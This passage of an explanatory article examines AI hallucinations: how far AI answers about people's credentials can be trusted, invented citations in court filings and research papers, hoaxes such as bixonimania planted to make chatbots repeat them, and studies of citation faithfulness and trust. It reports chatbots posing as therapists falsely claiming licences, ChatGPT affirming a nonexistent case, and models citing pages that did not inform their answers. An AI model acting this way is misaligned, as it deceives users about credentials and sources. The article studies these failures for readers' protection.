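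Monperrus also tried using models to find errors in the biographies. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5% of the known errors and raised few false alarms, but he had given it a list of false statements to look for, which someone looking up a stranger wouldn't have.

### How much a "yes" is worth

An AI system that is usually right about people can still be poor at catching impostors. Suppose users look up 10,000 people, of whom 9,900 are genuine and 100 are impostors. Suppose also that an AI system confirms the credentials of 95% of the genuine people and 60% of the impostors, while an official register confirms those of 99% of the genuine people and 1% of the impostors. All of these numbers are invented.

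| Check | Genuine people confirmed | Impostors confirmed | Chance that a confirmed person is an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer | 9,405 | 60 | 1 in 158 |
| Official register | 9,801 | 1 | About 1 in 9,800 |

Before any check, a given person had a 1 in 100 chance of being an impostor. A "yes" from the AI system lowers that chance only to 1 in 158, although the system answers correctly about 94% of the time. Nearly all of those correct answers are about genuine people.

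The calculation is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of being genuine after a "yes" = odds before × (share of genuine people confirmed ÷ share of impostors confirmed)

The odds that the person is genuine start at 99 to 1. A confirmation from the AI system multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, while one from the register multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99. The system's confirmations would be more useful if it confirmed fewer impostors. Recognising every genuine person would only raise its multiplier to about 1.7.

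That share is unlikely to stay fixed, because impostors can raise it. A man who fills three social networks with pictures of himself in team clothing raises his chance of being confirmed. If he raises it to 95%, the multiplier is 1 and the user learns nothing from the AI system's "yes". Asking a second chatbot adds little if it reads the same profiles.

The starting odds also depend on the situation. A woman whose new boyfriend has begun asking for investments might reasonably think there is an even chance that he is lying. A "yes" from the AI system in this example lowers that chance only to 39%, while a "yes" from the register lowers it to 1%.

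A "no" is harder to interpret. The AI system fails to confirm 40 of the impostors but also 495 genuine people, so more than nine in ten of those it fails to confirm are genuine. The register does better, but it still fails to confirm as many genuine people as impostors, 99 of each. Even a missing register entry is only a reason to telephone and ask, and it would be unfair to treat it as proof.

### How official registers work and where they fall short

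A register can be this much better because the people listed don't write their own entries. A licensing body asks for evidence of a doctor's identity and medical degree before adding them, and changes the entry if the doctor retires or a tribunal suspends them. Britain's General Medical Council has an online register that shows where and when each doctor qualified, whether they hold a licence to practise, and any current restrictions. Marsh's patient could find Leeds listed there, and a patient who had read the overview about Ed Hope could check for a suspension.

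Other credentials are harder to look up. American states license doctors separately, so a search in one state may miss a doctor's licence or disciplinary record in another, although the Federation of State Medical Boards runs a free national search. Universities in Britain and the United States commonly confirm degrees through services that charge a fee, and some also require the graduate's consent. These checks are practical for an employer but not for someone arranging a first date. Some occupations have no official register. Anyone in Britain may legally work as a "counsellor", for example, and the voluntary registers list only those who choose to join.

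A register may also record something slightly different from what the reader wants to check. An American medical licence generally covers medicine as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a surgeon has special training in eyelids. Parikh and colleagues checked the surgeons in their study against a specialist society's directory and found that only 70% of those with the right training were members. Absence from such a directory is therefore only weak evidence that a surgeon lacks the training, though a listing is informative.

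An impostor can also use a real doctor's name and register entry. The register may confirm that a Dr Helen Marsh qualified at Leeds and holds a licence, but it can't show that the woman offering injections in a rented room is Dr Marsh. A patient can check by contacting the real doctor through a hospital switchboard, using a number found independently, since the number on the woman's own website would only lead back to her.

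Sometimes the register itself is wrong. A woman with a forged New Zealand medical degree stayed on Britain's medical register for more than two decades and worked as a psychiatrist, until a journalist looked into her past. A court jailed her in 2023. An AI answer that confirmed her credentials would have repeated a falsehood from an excellent source.

AI systems could make registers easier to use. Many people don't know which body licenses a physiotherapist or an investment adviser, and chatbots tend to answer well-documented questions like this correctly. Monperrus noticed that GPT-5 recommended checking other sources for accurate and current details about him, which he considers good practice. For a patient looking up a surgeon, the name of the right register and a link to its search page would be more useful than a paragraph about the surgeon's career.

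### Chatbots that claim to have licences

Chatbots sometimes invent credentials for themselves. In April 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that chatbots that Instagram users had set up as therapists said they were licensed and gave licence numbers when asked. A model told to play a therapist tends to answer as a therapist would, and a real therapist can usually give a licence number. Since January 2026, California has barred AI developers from implying that their products hold a health-care licence.

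Checking a chatbot's claim to be a licensed therapist does not require a search, unlike checking a claim about Dr Marsh, because licensing bodies license only people. If the license number the chatbot gives appears in a register, it belongs to somebody else.

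## How do fabrications get into court filings, research papers and later AI answers?

Professionals also believe false AI answers, and some pass them on in their work. A judge who reads about an invented case in a legal brief, or a doctor who reads about an invented study in a journal, doesn't see the AI answer it came from and has more reason to trust it. Most of the evidence concerns citations, because anyone with the right database can check whether a court case or research paper exists.

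### Invented cases in court

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT, and their brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers handed in supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written, as Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision.

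Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, began the public database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin adds a case when a court has found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system invented, and he includes a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database covers only errors that somebody caught, so it doesn't show how many invented cases judges have read and believed.

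Most of the people in the American entries are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 1,492 American cases, 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. But the cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in a little over nine months of 2026. Only 117 of the 587 entries name the AI tool. ChatGPT is the most common, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers, so lawyers who pay for a specialised tool still need to check its output.

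The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, though he will probably find more. He mainly credits better AI models and tools, and he told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

The fall might also mean the errors have become harder to catch. Up to December 2025, invented citations were the most common type in the database, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations, according to Social Science Space (2026). In February 2026 a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law, in a ruling discussed in *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026). An opposing lawyer can catch an invented case just by looking it up, but a false quotation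 cites a real decision, which the lawyer has to read to discover that the words aren't there.

Some lawyers have kept citing invented cases even after a court caught them. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised it wouldn't happen again and then, as a judge noted, cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

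In a British case from October 2026, a senior prosecutor deciding whether to go on prosecuting a boy for something he had allegedly done at the age of 11 referred three times in her written reasons to *R v J*, a case that does not exist. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) relays a report in the Guardian that the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary web search. Her superior confirmed her decision to prosecute six days later, and the error stood for more than five months, until prosecutors disclosed the document and the boy's lawyers looked up the case. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not changed the outcome.

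This was at least the second time that the Crown Prosecution Service had put an invented case before the High Court (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). A separate British list, kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that same month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

### Invented studies in research papers

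Researchers can count invented references on a much larger scale, because publishers make millions of reference lists available to software. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references for *Fabricated citations*, a research letter published in The Lancet in May 2026. The references came from about 2.5 million biomedical papers, dated January 2023 to mid-February 2026, in the free archive PubMed Central.

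Each of these references carried an identifier, a number that should lead to one particular publication. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), software looked up the identifier and compared the publication it led to with the one the reference described. If the two didn't match and further filters found no innocent explanation, the software searched for the title in four large databases, including Google Scholar. The researchers counted the reference as fabricated if none of the databases had the title. If any of them did, the authors had probably given the wrong number.

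Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about 1 paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The rate rose to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two. In the worst example the researchers describe, 18 of the 30 references in a paper on urinary surgery were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow subject, listed real urologists as authors and had plausible dates.

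The method has a precision of 91%, so a few hundred of the 4,046 references it flagged may be genuine. It probably missed many more fabrications than that. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the researchers left out references without identifiers and did not measure how many fabrications their software missed.

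A second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), produced much higher numbers. It examined 111 million references from a sample of PubMed Central and from three sites where researchers post papers before journals review them. The researchers searched for every cited title, whether or not the reference had an identifier. Some genuine titles fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, but the share of unmatched titles was stable until late 2022 and then rose. The researchers treated the rise as fabrication by AI. By August 2025, the rise amounted to 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a site used mainly by social scientists and lawyers. They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025.

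By one estimate, there were about 8,100 fabricated references in PubMed Central alone in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. The two audits did not cover exactly the same papers, but the difference is probably mainly because Topaz and colleagues counted only fabrications with an identifier attached, so their total is best read as a minimum. The larger estimate assumes that nothing other than fabrication made titles harder to match after 2022.

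Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing, which makes AI a likely cause of much of the increase. But neither audit proves that AI wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues mention two other possible causes, deliberate fraud and paper mills, which are businesses that sell low-quality or fake research papers.

Both audits found that the rise was steepest from mid-2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz and colleagues explain the delay partly by the months journals take to publish papers. But the rise came at about the same time on sites where papers appear within days, so publication time can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that researchers had by then begun using AI tools that search for literature and write the references.

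Researchers with less experience seem more likely to let an invented reference through. On arXiv, one of the three sites, senior authors whose papers contained such references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. They probably knew less of the literature, so an unfamiliar title would have been less likely to strike them as odd. The fabricated references also tended to name well-known scientists, which makes a reference seem less in need of checking.

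Specialists in AI and computing have made the same mistake. The detection company GPTZero found invented references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, according to *HALLMARK* (2026). *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Hua and colleagues, 2026) found them in 2.3% of the papers at a 2026 conference on computing education.

Invented references are more dangerous in review articles, where the references are the evidence, than in papers with their own findings, which can still be right. In the Lancet audit, reviews had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers. Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the invented studies, and that some appear in the systematic reviews doctors use to choose treatments. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4%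 of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

### Requests for books and records that do not exist

People also find invented references and ask libraries for the works. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist, though the list credited them to real novelists. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list, and nobody checked the titles before publication. At least one librarian later reported requests for books from the list.

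LLRX's *How to Spot AI Hallucinations Like a Reference Librarian* describes a client who brought a librarian 47 citations from ChatGPT, 31 of them invented. One of the fabrications named a real journal and a plausible author for a study that nobody had carried out.

Invented references are harder for archivists to rule out than for librarians. A librarian can search a worldwide catalogue and be fairly sure that a book was never published, but an archive holds letters and files that exist in one copy and may not appear in any catalogue. An archivist may spend hours looking for a record before concluding that it never existed, and the researcher may suspect that the archive has lost or is hiding it. In 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives hold records of wars and prisoners, warned researchers that chatbots can invent archival references.

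There is no good count of requests to libraries for works that don't exist. A librarian at the Library of Virginia estimated in late 2025 that ChatGPT had produced about 15% of the reference questions the library received by email, but only some of those were requests for nonexistent works.

### How a published falsehood becomes a source

When an AI answer repeats a false claim from a web page and someone copies that answer onto another page, the next search may find the claim on both pages.

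In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to test whether AI systems would repeat it. She put two sham papers online that blamed the condition on blue light from screens. She made the hoax obvious to a careful reader by using the psychiatric term "mania" for an eye condition, thanking a professor at Starfleet Academy in one paper, and stating in the text that it was made up. Within weeks, several leading chatbots were describing bixonimania as a real condition. Other researchers later cited one of the sham papers in a medical journal, which retracted their article in 2026 after a journalist asked about it.

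Journalists have run similar tests by posting harmless made-up claims about themselves. Some AI search tools repeated the claims within about a day, while others did not. The man accused of posing as a 49ers player allegedly also got AI search tools to repeat false claims he posted on social media.

The tests show that AI search tools can retrieve a false page and present its contents as fact. But the false pages in these tests had little or no competition. Nobody else had written about bixonimania, so a search for it could find only the hoax. Planting a false claim about diabetes would probably be much harder, because there are thousands of good pages about it. An ordinary doctor's career is more like bixonimania, since a false page about it may be one of only a few.

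Invented references can come to look real in a similar way. Google Scholar creates entries for works it knows only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that lead to no real publication. A student who looks up an invented study may take such an entry as confirmation that the study exists. These entries can also mislead researchers looking for fabrications. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as genuine if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented study that enough papers had cited would have passed their test.

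Phantom references existed before chatbots, but Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, argues that AI has sped up the problem, and that tools which search the open web pick up references that were already false. He finds that tools which search only academic databases have largely stopped inventing references, although they still make small errors.

A judge who exposes an invented case usually has to name it, so the name then appears in a genuine decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the big legal databases mark these names so that lawyers don't mistake them for precedents.

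#### AI-written pages as sources

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, found that about 16% of AI search tools' sources were AI-generated. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected the 26,266 pages that the answers cited. Their software could read the text of 19,154 of these pages, and a commercial detector classified 3,056 of those as AI-generated. The share ranged from about 7% for ChatGPT to 28% for Copilot.

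The true share may be higher. The detector labeled none of 200 human-written texts as AI-written, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. Some of the pages it judged may also have been written by a person and then polished with AI.

Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the pages were accurate, and an AI-written page can be correct. So the audit is not evidence that 16% of the sources were false, or that any false ones began as AI answers. Its closest evidence of a fabrication passing from one AI answer to another involves Factually, a self-described "AI-powered research tool" that carries the caveat "Accuracy is hard." The four tools cited 28 Factually pages that the detector classified as AI-generated, so in those cases one AI system was probably using another's answer as a source.

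These studies don't establish that the written record as a whole is getting worse. That would require checking the accuracy of similar pages from different years, which none of them did. Zhao and colleagues expect future models to learn invented references from the papers they train on, which is plausible but still a prediction. Errors were also common before. Systematic reviews cited in the Lancet audit found them in about a quarter of the references in medical journals, though most were things like a misspelled name or a wrong year.

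### Who catches the errors

Opposing lawyers were the most reliable check in these cases. The airline's lawyers in *Mata* and the boy's lawyers in the British case had access to legal databases and stood to gain from finding a mistake. The prosecutor's superior had no such reason to look up *R v J*. Opponents are a weaker safeguard when they can't afford a lawyer or don't know how to search for a case, and journal articles have no opposing side to check them.

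Peer reviewers and editors let many invented references through. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 papers with unmatched references from their posting on bioRxiv, a site for biology papers awaiting review, to publication in a journal. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the fabricated references. Reviewers usually want to know whether the experiment was sound and gain little by looking up individual references.

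Editors catch more invented references when they check for them deliberately. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers during their final checks. Another AI conference, ICLR 2026, screened its submissions with software and rejected papers after confirming that they contained invented references. It also reported a significant number of false alarms, according to *HALLMARK*.

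Badalova and Mayr tested five free reference checkers on 104 references they had already checked by hand. Thirty-three of the references had serious faults, such as an invented title or the wrong authors.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
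| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Many of the false alarms came from practical problems, such as software misreading a PDF or a database lacking an obscure book. Suppose an author runs RefChecker on 50 references, one of which is invented. At the rates in this test, RefChecker would almost certainly flag the invented one, along with about 25 of the sound ones. The author would then have to look up about 26 references instead of 50. An editor with 5,000 submissions would need a lot of help to check the flagged references, and could not fairly reject a paper just because the software had flagged some of them.

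These programs check whether a source exists and whether its details are right. They don't detect when an author cites a real paper for a finding it doesn't contain, an error that Zhao and colleagues consider more common than an invented title. Someone has to read the paper to catch it.

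## Do links to sources help readers catch false statements?

AI search tools put links beside their statements so that readers can check them. A reader who opens a link may find that the page doesn't support the statement. But links can also make an answer look already checked, so readers may trust it more without opening any of them. Which effect is stronger depends on how the software chose the links and how readers use them.

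### How an answer gets its links

Some systems write the links as part of the answer. Command R+, a model Cohere built for this kind of work, first predicts which pages are relevant and which it should cite. It then writes an answer without citations and writes it again with them.

Other systems add links after writing the answer, by searching for pages that match each sentence. This tends to find pages that agree with the answer, whether or not it is true. Suppose a system has wrongly answered that Dr Helen Marsh, the invented cardiologist who trained at Leeds, went to medical school in Bristol. A search based on that sentence will favour the conference programme that misprinted her biography over a page that correctly gives Leeds, because the programme matches the sentence more closely.

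A third method pairs each statement with a quoted passage, so the reader doesn't have to search through a long page. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the example of Elicit, a research tool that shows extracts from a paper next to the answer it drew from them. An extract can still mislead if it stops just before an important qualification.

Developers can add a second model to any of these methods to check the first model's answers. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a medical system that checks each claim in an answer after the model has written it.

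### Citation recall and citation precision

The two usual measures of citation quality come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements about the world

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

A citation that supports only part of a statement usually earns nothing. It counts towards precision only if the statement's citations together support all of it and none of them does so alone. Here is a short invented answer about Dr Marsh, with a citation check for each sentence:

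| Sentence | Pages cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a consultant cardiologist. | Hospital profile, which confirms it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| She qualified at Leeds and later worked in Toronto. | Alumni newsletter (Leeds only) and a charity's website (Toronto only) | Yes, by the two together | 2 of 2 |
| She treats heart-rhythm disorders and has written a textbook on them. | Hospital profile (the disorders only) and a dermatologist's home page (neither) | No | 0 of 2 |
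| She won a national teaching award. | None | No | None cited |

Citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. The hospital profile does not count for the third sentence because none of the pages cited there mentions a textbook.

A system could raise its recall by citing hundreds of pages for every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. It could get perfect precision by citing one excellent page for one sentence and nothing for the rest. Readers can't check as many statements when recall is low, and they open more pages that don't help when precision is low.

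Neither measure tests whether a statement is true. A sentence that named Bristol as Marsh's medical school and cited the misprinted programme would get full marks on both.

The four search tools that Liu and colleagues tested in early 2023 averaged 51.5% citation recall (the share of sentences fully supported by their citations) and 74.5% citation precision (the share of citations that support their sentence), but those products are long out of date. Tools whose answers people rated as more helpful tended to have lower citation precision. Liu and colleagues suspect that some tools copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant. With only four tools, the pattern could be a coincidence, but it gives no reason to think that a helpful-looking answer has good citations.

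### When a page agrees with an answer but was not the reason for it

A model may have learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, state this from memory, and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They call a citation faithful only if the page supports the statement and influenced the model to write it. The link looks the same to the reader whether or not the page influenced the model.

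To look for post-rationalisation, the researchers had Command R+ answer real search questions from Wikipedia passages. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other passages and asked the questions again. A bare phrase contains no evidence, so adding it should not have made the model cite a passage. But when the researchers added the phrase to a relevant passage that the model had not cited before, the model cited that passage for the same statement 57% of the time, compared with 12% for random passages.

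The 57% comes from a test designed to provoke unfaithful citations in a single model, and some of the relevant passages may have supported the statement anyway. The test is good evidence that the model sometimes matched words when choosing citations, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, so 57% is not the share of all citations that are unfaithful.

Why a model cites a page matters little to readers who open it, because they can check whether it supports the claim. It matters more to readers who see the link and assume that the system has consulted the page. Suppose Marsh gives up her licence and the official register removes her name. A system that answers from memory might still describe her as licensed and link to the register. Readers who opened the register would discover the mistake, but the link would reassure those who didn't.

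### Software that checks the citations

People can check a few hundred citations by hand, but a search engine produces far more. Stanford researchers developed SourceCheckup, which automates the work for medical answers. It splits an answer into separate statements, fetches the cited pages and has a language model judge whether they support each statement. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* explains that doctors and patients need supporting sources to guard against hallucinations, and that there had been very little evidence on whether models could provide them.

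*When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that valid links did not ensure that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model had searched for documents first. The article distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader plans to do. An ordinary link often shows only that the source exists. SourceCheckup also checks whether the source supports the claim, but a claim can pass that check because a supplement seller's blog says the same thing.

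Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tried to measure all of this together. They took 11,200 questions from 28 online communities on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance, and put them to ten models from five companies. They then compared 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages. A citation could fail in three ways:

- The answer misrepresented the page or added something that wasn't there (30.6% of citations).
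- The page was an unsuitable type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question (27.1%).
- The page's purpose conflicted with the user's, such as a promotional page cited on a factual question (5.1%).

About a fifth of all citations failed only because the type of source was unsuitable. Software that checks only whether a page supports a claim would have passed all of these citations.

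The models that represented their sources most accurately often chose less suitable ones. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in 12.3% of citations, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations, but only 8.0% of its sources were unsuitable. Models from the same company had similar profiles, which Seo and colleagues attribute mainly to the company's search software. That is plausible, but models from the same company also share training methods, and the comparison can't fully separate the effect of training from that of search software.

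Better reasoning in newer models may help them use a page accurately without helping the search software find a better page. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented its sources about half as often as its standard model (18.0% against 34.1%), but the share of unsuitable sources hardly changed.

The overall rates have several limitations. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, made all the judgements, though it agreed well with people on hand-checked samples. The researchers could retrieve only 58.3% of the distinct pages cited. They judged suitability by type of source, so a blog by a leading heart specialist would score the same as any other medical blog. They chose subjects where companies have a commercial interest in the answer, which probably made promotional sources more common than they would be for questions about history.

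When the researchers asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations misrepresented the page. A reader would have had to open the links to find the difference.

Across the ten models, 71.3% to 96.1% of answers contained at least one citation that failed in some way. A reader who opens one link and finds nothing wrong therefore learns little about the answer's other links.

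### Do links make people trust an answer more?

Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search*. The study ran in March and April 2024 with 4,927 American adults, whose age, gender and ethnicity broadly matched the population. Li and Aral registered their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand, which makes it harder to select favourable results later. Each participant read Google's AI-written answers to nine search queries. One group saw the answers without links, and another saw the same text with clickable links.

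After each answer, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. The researchers reversed the score for bias and averaged the five ratings to get a measure of trust. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend interested in the subject.

Links raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121 on a seven-point scale. These effects are small but probably not due to chance. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the groups 500 times, only 3% of the reshuffles produced a difference in trust as large as the real one. The links had a larger effect on people without a college degree.

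Li and Aral then tested whether links had to work to increase trust. For seven of the nine queries, they made a second version of the answer with one faulty link. The link was broken in five of these versions and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. People who saw the faulty version trusted the answer only 0.021 points less, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid.

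That conclusion is reasonable but slightly stronger than the data support. Allowing for sampling error, the true loss of trust could have been about 0.05 points, or roughly half the benefit of having links. The other links in each answer were also good, so a participant who opened one of those would have found nothing wrong.

Most participants probably never opened the faulty link. Those who saw links made about one extra click for every three answers and spent six seconds longer on each answer. People paid most attention to the first answer they read, but even in that answer, a faulty link did not measurably reduce their trust.

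The experiment's main limitation is that it measured trust, not whether people caught errors, and trusting an answer more is not a mistake if the answer is sound. Many of the queries were also about disputed policies, such as whether gun control reduces crime, so they involved no simple fact that a linked source could confirm or refute.

One answer comes closer to a test of error detection, though the researchers didn't plan it as one. They had searched for government policies to fight inflation, and Google's answer included raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation. One of the linked articles was titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links still raised people's trust in this answer by a statistically significant amount. The source that could have exposed the error seems to have made the answer more convincing, though this was only one of nine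 queries and can't settle the matter.

#### Highlighting had a larger effect than links

Another group saw highlighted statements instead of links. Green supposedly meant that Google had found similar content on the web, and orange that it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting reduced trust by 0.157 points compared with plain answers. Trust was 0.338 points lower for versions with only orange than for versions with both colours. People also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer, so the colours do not seem to have encouraged closer reading.

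Li and Aral report that showing the system's confidence, whether high or low, makes people less trusting. But no participant saw an answer with only green (high-confidence) highlighting, so the experiment didn't test the effect of showing high confidence alone. Participants also rated whole answers, so we can't tell whether they doubted the orange (low-confidence) statements in particular or became warier of everything.

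#### What happens when every link is irrelevant?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people each ask ten questions of their choice. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The researchers found the citations by entering the finished answer into Google, so the citations could not have made the answers more accurate. For some participants, they replaced all the citations with random ones from other people's questions.

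Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants therefore responded to poor citations, unlike participants in Li and Aral's experiment. This is probably because every random citation was irrelevant, and participants could discover this by hovering over its number to see the web address. An address about baking under an answer about the Moon is easier to notice than one broken link among several good ones.

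Participants looked at an address in this way for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. They trusted those answers less. When the citations they looked at were random, they trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations. Ding and colleagues describe looking at an address as checking, but they recorded only whether people displayed it, not whether they opened or read the page. The experiment also doesn't show that looking reduced trust, because people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look.

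Looking at a link's address can help a reader reject an unsuitable source, but it doesn't show whether a respected medical website contains the statement attributed to it. Some doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* checked AI answers by considering how reliable the references were, which gave them a sense of security. One preferred Perplexity because "I can check which sources it uses."

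### What do people catch when they read the source?

Irons and colleagues tested more directly whether sources help, by asking participants to find the wrong answers. They gave 162 Americans AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, covering details such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were false but plausible. For example, one gave the location of a study in Scotland as Alberta.

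A third of the participants could read the whole article, a third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The researchers excluded articles for which participants had hardly used this help, so the results show what people can do when they check but don't measure how often they would check.

Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, at 81% to 86%, but the groups made very different mistakes. People who saw the AI explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers as correct, although only about 70% were.

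The published averages allow a rough estimate of how many errors each group caught. If *w* is the share of false answers that people accepted, and 30% of answers were false, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = 0.6*w* − 0.3

For the group with explanations, this gives 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.6*w* − 0.3, so *w* is about 0.60. In other words, they accepted about 60% of the false answers and caught the other 40%. The same calculation for the other groups gives these results:

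| What people could read | Average time per answer | False answers caught | True answers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 seconds | About 81% | About 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | About 40% | About 2% |

Quoted paragraphs helped people catch about twice as many errors as explanations did. They were also faster to use than the full article, but people rejected more true answers with them, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes left out the evidence. This matters most for answers that draw on several parts of a text, where people with the whole article were more accurate than those with explanations. They also seemed to do somewhat better than those with paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance.

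Which kind of help is best also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 90 of 1,000 answers are false and readers behave as they did in the experiment. With paragraphs, they would catch about 73 false answers but reject about 145 true ones. With explanations, they would catch about 36 and reject about 17. Someone looking up a film's release date might prefer the explanations, but someone checking a surgeon's licence should prefer the paragraphs, because wrongly doubting a true answer only means searching again.

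A second model may still be useful as a checker, despite the poor result for explanations. The researchers told participants that another AI would check each answer, but they had instructed it to explain why the answer was appropriate. It sometimes flagged a false answer anyway. A model told to look for errors would probably have helped more. But readers may not know which instructions a checker received, and in this experiment the explanations also made participants trust the original answers more. Irons and colleagues suggest that people became less critical because the explanation recommended a decision, whereas the paragraphs left the decision to them.

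A second model might help more if it checked the answer before the reader saw it. It could remove unsupported claims or send them back for correction, so catching errors wouldn't depend on the reader. Readers would still need a way to verify the answer, because the second model can make mistakes too.

### When does a link work as a check?

A link exposes a false statement only if the reader opens it, the page doesn't repeat the falsehood, and the reader notices the disagreement. Suppose 1,000 people read a false statement with a link beside it and 100 of them open the link, which is probably an overestimate because people rarely click on sources in AI answers. If the page contains the correct information in 70 of those cases, and 80% of those readers notice the disagreement, 56 of the 1,000 people discover the error through the link.

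These figures are invented, except the last, which is close to the result for quoted paragraphs. They suggest that better pages and clearer passages can help only the few readers who look at them. Showing the relevant passage beside the answer might reach more people, because they would not have to open anything. But none of these experiments tested this during ordinary searches, and readers might learn to ignore the passages as they ignore links.

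Links may also stop some people from checking elsewhere, such as in an official register. In this example, the links do more harm than good if they lead more than 56 of the 1,000 readers to skip a check that would have exposed the error. We don't know whether this happens, because no experiment here compared how often people with and without links checked another source.

A link also helps only if the linked page isn't the source of the mistake. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the article was always the standard for correctness, so a careful reader could catch every false answer. On the web, a link may lead to the material that misled the system, such as the supposed 49ers player's own social media posts.

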